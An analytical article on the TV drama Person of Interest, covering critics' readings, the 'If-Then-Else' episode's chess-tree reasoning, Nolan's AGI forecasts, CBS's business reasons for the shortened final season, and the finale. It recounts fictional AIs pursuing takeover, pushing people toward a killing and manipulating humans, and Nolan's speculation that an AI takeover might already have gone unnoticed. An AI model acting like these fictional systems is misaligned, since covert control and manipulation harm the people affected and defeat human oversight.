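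Nussbaum's more fundamental objection is that the series takes the Machine's necessity for granted. It assumes that terrorists would have struck America again and again without the Machine, and she thinks this fatally weakens any case the show makes against surveillance. Nolan had told Smithsonian magazine that the show assumed the Machine could do good in the right hands, which he admitted might be controversial. He rejected the suggestion that this made the series an apology for the NSA. That is fair as an account of his intentions, but Nussbaum is right about the effect. Viewers watched the Machine save somebody nearly every week, and after a hundred episodes it is hard to imagine the country better off without it.

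### Thinking through a gunfight

"If-Then-Else," written by Denise Thé and broadcast on January 6, 2015, mostly depicts the Machine's reasoning. Samaritan has attacked the New York stock exchange, and the market is collapsing. Finch, Root, Reese and Fusco go to the exchange to install software that will stabilize the market, but gunmen corner them in a break room. Shaw is on a subway train with a man who has a security code they need, while another passenger threatens to blow himself up. Root asks the Machine for help. The picture freezes, and the Machine begins to test plans.

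In the first version, Finch and Root head for the security room while Reese and Fusco try to take the elevator controls. Finch dies. The Machine returns to the starting point and swaps the pairs, and this time Reese and Root die. In both versions Shaw shoots the bomber and the police arrest her. The Machine then tries keeping the group together and having Shaw talk the bomber out of it.

Flashbacks to 2003 explain the method by showing Finch teaching the Machine chess. A chess program treats the game as a tree, in which every legal move is a branch and every possible reply is a further branch. The program follows the branches some way ahead, judges the positions it reaches and works back to the move with the best prospects. The branches multiply too fast for any computer to follow them all, so it has to abandon the poor ones early. The Machine also saves time in the last simulation by no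 longer working out exactly what people will say. The characters speak flat descriptions of their lines instead, which is funny.

This kind of tree is central to most programs that play board games, but Nussbaum, who has a background in computer science, goes too far when she calls it a core component of all real-world AI design. She is better on what the search would be like for the Machine, which sees its friends die on every branch it rejects. A mind that worked this way could easily come to place little value on a single life. Finch tells the Machine that he dislikes chess because the game comes from an age that valued kings above pawns, and that real people are not pieces to sacrifice.

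The Machine runs out of time and sends the team off with a plan that gives them a 2.07 percent chance of surviving, rather than settling on one that saves most of them, as PopMatters describes it. Shaw arrives with explosives, and the odds rise to 22.48 percent. Then the elevator stops, and somebody has to press a button across the hall. Shaw kisses Root, gets out and presses it, and a Samaritan agent shoots her as the doors close. Because Shaw makes the sacrifice herself, the Machine never has to break Finch's rule. The writers also needed Shaw to be absent for a while because Sarah Shahi, who played her, was pregnant.

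They had tested the rule more severely a season earlier. In "Death Benefit," the Machine sends the team the number of a congressman who is helping to bring Samaritan into use, and they realize that it wants them to kill him. Finch refuses, and Samaritan comes online. Partly because of this dilemma, Watts thought the series might be the most consistently well-thought-out treatment of AI he had seen. He also admired how alien the Machine remained. When it first speaks to Reese, it uses single words cut from different people's recorded voices, like a ransom note.

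### What the makers believed

Nolan meant some of this as prediction. Many writers on AI expect a "Singularity," when machine intelligence rapidly advances beyond human control, and some imagine human and artificial minds merging into one. Nolan told io9 that life on Earth had not developed that way, and pointed to the Cretaceous period (he probably meant the Cambrian, known for its explosion of new life forms). He expected several AIs to compete for a time, short or long, and to use people against one another.

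Nolan's model for a second Machine was the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which an American defense computer discovers its Soviet counterpart. The two computers in the film join forces, but Nolan kept his as rivals. Samaritan, the second AI, spends two seasons trying to destroy the Machine, its only competitor, so the series makes a better case that several AIs might appear than that several would last.

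Nolan did not expect even one AI to have a single mind. He told io9 that the Machine was like the CIA, which in 1959 had one group planning to kill Fidel Castro and another down the hall trying to win him over. The Machine could be one thing to Finch and another to Root, and both would be genuine.

He also thought that people might not notice a takeover. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, from January 2015, he said he liked to make a game of Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's public warnings about AI by asking, "What if it already happened?" He said people have learned to stop seeing the hand of a god in the weather, and have heard so many conspiracy theories that they might refuse to believe in a real one. The idea works well in a thriller because nobody can disprove it, but for the same reason it gives little evidence about real AI. Samaritan is also a poor example of an unnoticed takeover, because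 it crashes the stock market.

Plageman worried more about the race to build such systems. He told Maass that the closest comparison was the Manhattan Project, except that the competitors now included young Silicon Valley billionaires as well as governments. He advised people to look up DeepMind, the London AI company, which Google had bought that January.

Semafor reported that Nolan sought out Musk and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and that he credits them and his writers for the show's technical foresight, though it did not say what any of them contributed. In one episode the heroes fight over a shipment of game consoles because they need the graphics chips, the type of chip that AI companies now buy by the hundreds of thousands. In *Person of Interest DVD*, Omohundro (2014) wrote that he had discussed the future of AI with Nolan and Plageman for a feature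 on the season-three discs, but he did not claim to have advised on the scripts.

### The 2014 forecast

In October 2013, Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that a machine as smart as a human being was still "a long way off." That same month, he was struck by an idea from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books. He said in Press and Appearances' *Executive Producers Jonah Nolan and Greg Plageman Talk Person of Interest* (2013) that by the time anyone realized they had built something as smart as themselves, it would probably already be twice as smart.

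By May 2014 he had become much bolder. He told io9 that "some form of AGI or some roughly human-like form of intelligence" would emerge within 5 to 10 years, perhaps while the show was still on air. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. He gave BuzzFeed a similar ten-year forecast that year. Semafor quoted the BuzzFeed forecast in May 2025 and wrote that it "now seems about right."

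No such AI existed when the show ended in 2016, and the ten years ended in May 2024. By then chatbots could hold a conversation, write short programs and pass professional exams. That arguably satisfies the looser half of Nolan's sentence, "some roughly human-like form of intelligence," but it does not meet the usual definition of AGI, because those systems still failed at a great many desk jobs.

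AI has improved enormously since then. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI has since moved on to harder mathematics. Anyone who defines AGI by difficult intellectual work can say that Nolan was only slightly early. A definition that covers every kind of desk work is much harder to meet, because a system can excel at mathematics and still be unreliable at ordinary office jobs.

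## Why was the last season cut to 13 episodes, and how did the series end?

The fourth season ended in May 2015 with Samaritan in control and Finch's team on the run, carrying what was left of the Machine in a briefcase. CBS had renewed the show every March until then. This time it waited until May 11, after the finale's ratings were the show's lowest yet, and ordered 13 episodes instead of the usual 22 or 23.

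The trade site Deadline immediately reported that the renewal was for 13 episodes. But two days after the renewal, Nina Tassler, CBS's entertainment chairman, said the network had not decided on an episode count, according to TheWrap's *CBS Focuses on Colbert, Younger-Skewing Shows* (2015). She said CBS would hold the show until midseason, the months after New Year. Gizmodo had already run the headline *Person of Interest Renewed For What Will Probably Be Its Last Season*.

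CBS took ten months to agree. In November it published a schedule for January through April that did not include the show. The crew finished filming all 13 episodes without an answer from CBS. Plageman told IGN's Fowler and Goldman (2016) that people kept stopping him to ask when the show was coming back, and that he had nothing to tell them or the anxious cast and crew.

On January 9, 2016, Abrams told reporters he guessed this was the final season, according to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Likely Headed Into Final Season, J.J. Abrams Confirms* (2016). Three days later Glenn Geller, the new president of CBS Entertainment, would not confirm this, saying, "We haven't aired the show yet, so I'm not sure," as Bryant reported in *CBS Boss Weighs In on Futures of The Good Wife*. On March 16, CBS announced a premiere date and a few hours later confirmed that the season would be the last, according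 to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Officially Cancelled* (2016).

CBS then aired the episodes quickly. Malone's *New Season of 'Person of Interest' Is Its Last* gave the schedule as Tuesdays from May 3, with Mondays added from May 9. By the end of May, CBS had broadcast ten of the 13 episodes, and the last three followed weekly until June 21. TVLine called this "burning off" the season, the industry's term for airing leftover episodes quickly to get rid of them. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Secrets Behind Episode 100's 'Avalanche Of Grief'*, Nolan said he supposed he ought to feel slighted, but waiting for viewers to see the episodes had been agonizing and he was glad they could rush through them.

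### Who made money from the show

A network pays a studio for the right to broadcast a drama's new episodes and sells advertising around them. The show's owner can later sell the old episodes to cable channels, streaming services and foreign broadcasters. CBS got only the advertising income from *Person of Interest* because Warner Bros. owned the show and received the resale income, including the money from Netflix and the cable channel WGN America.

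*Elementary*, a drama about Sherlock Holmes in modern New York that CBS owned outright, shows how much resale could earn. In 2014, CBS head Les Moonves said resale brought in $2.7 million an episode, largely through deals with Hulu Plus and WGN America, according to TVWeek's *CBS Drama Series Bringing In 'Eye-Popping Numbers' in the Aftermarket* (2014). That comes to about $65 million for a 24-episode season.

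On May 19, 2016, midway through the last season of *Person of Interest*, Moonves compared the show with *Elementary* at an investor conference. CBS had made a profit of about $80 million on *Elementary* the year before and had only broken even on *Person of Interest*, according to *CBS CEO*, a report by the entertainment trade group MESA. Moonves explained that Warner Bros. "got all that additional revenue," according to TV Series Finale, a site that tracks cancellations, which cited The Hollywood Reporter.

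A network that owns a show can tolerate weak advertising income because it can resell every new episode. CBS did not own Person of Interest, so it had no resale income to make up for weak advertising. The advertising was presumably profitable by itself while 16 million people were watching on Thursdays, but by the fourth season the audience had fallen and it no longer was, so the show's ownership began to matter.

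The best evidence for this is a comparison that Deadline made in May 2015 and SpoilerTV reposted. Of the eight returning scripted series CBS renewed that day, *Person of Interest* was the only one it did not own and the only one that got a partial order. *NCIS: Los Angeles* and *Hawaii Five-0*, which CBS owned, had similar ratings and got full seasons. A year earlier, CBS had given another Warner Bros. drama, *The Mentalist*, a last-minute order of 13 episodes. Those turned out to be the show's last, though CBS had also declined to say beforehand whether they would be.

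In January 2016 Geller told reporters that ownership mattered in general but had not "come into play" with *Person of Interest* or with *Mike & Molly*, a Warner Bros. comedy that was also ending after 13 episodes, Promax (2016) reported. Four months later Moonves told investors that ownership was the difference. Investors like to hear that a company is keeping its profits, but his explanation fits the pattern of renewals and Geller's does not. Mitch Salem, a former business executive at NBC and ABC, reached the same conclusion as Moonves in ShowBuzzDaily's *Series Finale Review* (2016). He thought that the ratings would have been good enough in other circumstances, but that networks would no longer keep an expensive, marginal show without a share of the resale money.

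Moonves also said that shows a network owns generally get better time slots, TVLine recalled in 2026. But ownership may not explain why *Person of Interest* lost its Thursday slot after two seasons. Deadline noted that *The Mentalist* and *Without a Trace*, both from Warner Bros., had each kept theirs for four.

CBS confirmed the cancellation before any fifth-season episodes aired, so that season's ratings played no part in the decision. The episodes averaged 6.1 million same-day viewers, the lowest of any season. With recorded viewing included, the premiere's audience rose from 7.4 million to 10.1 million and the finale's from 6.5 million to 9 million.

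### Whose decision was it?

Nolan and Plageman realized early that the show was ending. In TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Talk Creative Freedom in the Final Season*, published the day before the premiere, Nolan said they had become part of "a business model that did not work for the network anymore" and had "read the writing on the wall." Plageman used the same phrase in remarks to IGN, which TV Series Finale reprinted, and said they had not wanted an ending that left everyone wondering whether the show would return, so they wrote a satisfying one.

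Five years later, Nolan gave Entertainment Weekly a bolder account. He said that CBS had come to use the show to fill gaps in its schedule, and that he and Plageman had decided to cancel it themselves by making this the last season.

These accounts differ mainly in emphasis. CBS cut the order, and Nolan and Plageman chose to treat the cut as final. The 2021 version, taken alone, makes that choice sound freer than it was, because only CBS could end the show. Abrams said in January 2016 that the plan might still change if the ratings were miraculous. After the 100th episode, Nolan told TV Insider that he wished they had ten more episodes for the story they had just begun.

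### What 13 episodes changed

Nolan had once joked that a 24-episode order is set at exactly the point where a showrunner will have a nervous breakdown, according to the Television Academy's *Showrunners with an Eye for Drama*. The last season was only 13 episodes, but he was also making *Westworld* for HBO on the floor above and rode the elevator between the two writers' rooms.

Plageman told TV Insider that knowing the end was near "really freed us up, creatively," and that with fewer episodes to fill, they had license to try a truly serialized show. Nolan was less satisfied after the finale. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets*, he listed things they had not been able to do and mentioned a "limit from the network" that had prevented a "full-tilt serialized season."

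The episode list supports both of them. The table shows whose number came up in each episode, with same-day viewers in millions.

| Episode | Date (2016) | Whose number | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "B.S.O.D." | Tue., May 3 | None | 7.4 |
| 2. "SNAFU" | Mon., May 9 | 30 people at once, mostly by mistake | 5.8 |
| 3. "Truth Be Told" | Tue., May 10 | A man investigating his brother's death | 7.3 |
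| 4. "6,741" | Mon., May 16 | None | 5.3 |
| 5. "ShotSeeker" | Tue., May 17 | A police analyst | 7.0 |
| 6. "A More Perfect Union" | Mon., May 23 | A couple about to marry | 5.5 |
| 7. "QSO" | Tue., May 24 | A radio host | 5.3 |
| 8. "Reassortment" | Tue., May 24 | A hospital patient | 4.9 |
| 9. "Sotto Voce" | Mon., May 30 | A man who is secretly a crime boss | 5.5 |
| 10. "The Day the World Went Away" | Tue., May 31 | Finch | 6.7 |
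| 11. "Synecdoche" | Tue., June 7 | The US president | 6.4 |
| 12. ".exe" | Tue., June 14 | Greer, under an alias | 6.3 |
| 13. "return 0" | Tue., June 21 | None | 6.5 |

Six episodes, the third and the fifth through ninth, are still about a stranger in trouble, though three of those cases lead back to Samaritan. One of the six, "Sotto Voce," reuses the twist from "Witness." The fourth episode, "6,741," takes place almost entirely in a simulation that Samaritan's agents are running in the captured Shaw's mind. From the tenth episode on, the numbers belong to people at the center of the war.

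CBS probably gained little from the weekly cases at this stage, since few people start watching a series in its last month. The cases make more sense if CBS really had not decided whether the season would be the last when the writers were planning it in 2015.

The shorter season left less room for several characters. Samaritan's agents had taken Control away at the end of the fourth season, and the writers never returned to her. In TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Tease the 'Delicious Fun' Series Finale*, Nolan named her story as a regret and joked that she was in a deep, dark hole awaiting the revival. He also missed Zoe Morgan, a professional fixer who had often helped Reese, and had wanted Elias to spend a whole season on the team. Shahi's maternity leave limited Shaw's scenes.

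Money was short too. Plageman said in TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses on Greg Plageman's Alternate Reality-Themed Directorial Debut* that the production cut a day of shooting from every episode except his, ".exe", and that he could not have made it without the extra day. Episode 100 added to the problem because, according to Nolan, its early budgets ran about 400 percent over.

### Root becomes the Machine

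In "The Day the World Went Away," Finch returns to the café where he took his former fiancée, Grace, on their first date, and Samaritan identifies him because it can search old camera footage. Its agents kill Elias, who is hiding him. Root drives Finch away, steering with her boot while she fires a rifle through the sunroof, until a Samaritan recruit named Blackwell shoots her. Blackwell's number had been among the 30 in "SNAFU," and the team had dismissed him as harmless.

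The police arrest Finch. In an interrogation room, he says that his friends have died because he followed his own rules, and he promises Samaritan, through the camera, that he will kill it. Then the Machine calls him in Root's voice, and he learns that Root is dead. The Machine frees every prisoner in the building so he can walk out. Reese and Shaw realize that Finch's number meant he was about to become a perpetrator as well as a victim.

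Nolan told TV Insider that he and Plageman had planned this since about the start of the third season. When someone at Comic-Con asked whether the Machine would ever have a voice, they said the fans would not like it. Root had wanted to get closer to the Machine since her first appearance, and Nolan thought she would have chosen to become part of it. Before she dies, Root argues that the dead are not quite gone, because the Machine has to model people so fully to predict them that they exist inside it. Her argument assumes that a good copy of a person is that person. Many philosophers would dispute this, and Shaw is not convinced at first either.

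Viewers also objected because Root and Shaw were in love. By the time the episode aired, viewers were protesting that television killed off gay and lesbian characters too readily, a habit known as "Bury Your Gays." Nolan told TVLine that he had not seen the other shows, that Root's story had always ended this way, and that they were not trying to "sucker-punch the audience." Plageman said that the relationship was real and that other members of the team would die too. Their defense is more convincing for Root's bond with the Machine than for her bond with Shaw. The two women had been apart for more than a season, and Root died in the episode that aired the day after their reunion.

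### The world without the Machine

Finch's weapon is Ice-9, a stolen computer virus that can destroy Samaritan but will also destroy the Machine and damage computers all over the world. TVLine asked why Finch had not mentioned it sooner. Nolan replied that it was the "nuclear" option, which nobody would use while there was another way, and that the series had hinted at such a weapon seasons earlier.

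In ".exe," Finch carries the virus into the National Security Agency and hesitates. The Machine shows him a simulation of how his friends' lives would have gone if he had never built it, in which Samaritan still comes into being and has nothing to oppose it. Plageman, who directed the episode and wrote it with Erik Mountain, told TV Insider that the idea grew out of Finch's grief over Carter, which had made him almost wish that the Machine had never existed.

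This is the closest the series comes to answering Nussbaum's complaint that it took the Machine's necessity for granted. The argument is weak because the Machine is giving evidence about its own value, though it isn't trying to save itself, since it encourages Finch to release the virus that will kill it. To stop Finch, Greer locks them both in a room and has the air removed. Greer dies, but Reese and Shaw connect the Machine to the building's network in time for it to save Finch, who then releases the virus.

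### "return 0"

Samaritan has kept a copy of itself in a vault at the Federal Reserve. Reese and Finch infect that copy too, but a compressed version escapes through a rooftop antenna to a satellite. The only way to stop it is to send a copy of the Machine after it, and whoever does so will die, because a missile is about to hit the roof. Finch, already bleeding from a gunshot wound, locks Reese in the vault and goes himself, but finds he is on the wrong roof. Reese, who made a deal with the Machine long ago to protect Finch, is on the building opposite with the real briefcase. He holds off Samaritan's agents until the upload finishes, and the missile kills him.

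In orbit, the Machine's copy defeats Samaritan's, although Samaritan had won tens of billions of times when Finch and Root ran small versions of the two AIs against each other in "ShotSeeker." The episode doesn't explain the reversal. When Fowler and Goldman asked about it, Nolan said that the earlier defeats had been training, and that the Machine was always going to win once both AIs were reduced to their essence. Plageman added that the virus had weakened Samaritan. Training is the better explanation, because the earlier contests had also used pared-down versions and Samaritan had sent its copy to the satellite to escape the virus.

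Nolan and Plageman's reasons for Reese's death are more persuasive. In the pilot, Finch hires a man who has given up on life and warns him that they will probably both be killed. Nolan said in TV Insider's *The 'Person of Interest' Bosses on the Series Finale's Farewells* that he had first written Reese standing on the Manhattan Bridge, about to jump, but could not get permission to film there. In the finale, Reese dies saving the man who saved him in the first episode. Plageman told Deadline, in an interview excerpted by TV Series Finale, that Reese had nobody else left, whereas Finch still had Grace to go back to. Nolan said they had Reese's death in mind from the beginning, though Plageman remembered that they had considered killing every character at some point.

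A week later, the world is recovering from the virus. A senator takes the blame, and the public never learns that two AIs were at war. Finch finds Grace, who had believed he was dead. Shaw kills Blackwell and takes in the team's dog. The copy of the Machine returns from the satellite to the team's abandoned subway station and plays messages the original left to remind it who it was. A pay phone rings in the street, and Shaw answers it.

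Nolan regretted that viewers could not tell that the voice Shaw hears is Root's. He had cut their conversation because it interrupted the music. The makers had planned to end on David Bowie's "Heroes" and had secured the rights, but then decided that the score by Ramin Djawadi, the show's composer, suited the scene better.

The ringing phone and the episode "Synecdoche" both look like setups for a sequel. In "Synecdoche," three people whom Reese and Finch once rescued turn out to be working for the Machine in Washington. Nolan denied that either was an attempt at a spinoff, and Plageman said the Washington team answered an old question about whether the Machine had other helpers. But neither man ruled out a return. Nolan called the finale "definitely the end of our story" and said he would happily watch a show about Shaw, Root and the Machine. They had written an ending that could close either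 the season or the whole series, because for most of the production they did not know which CBS would need. TVLine reported ten years later that nobody had continued the story.
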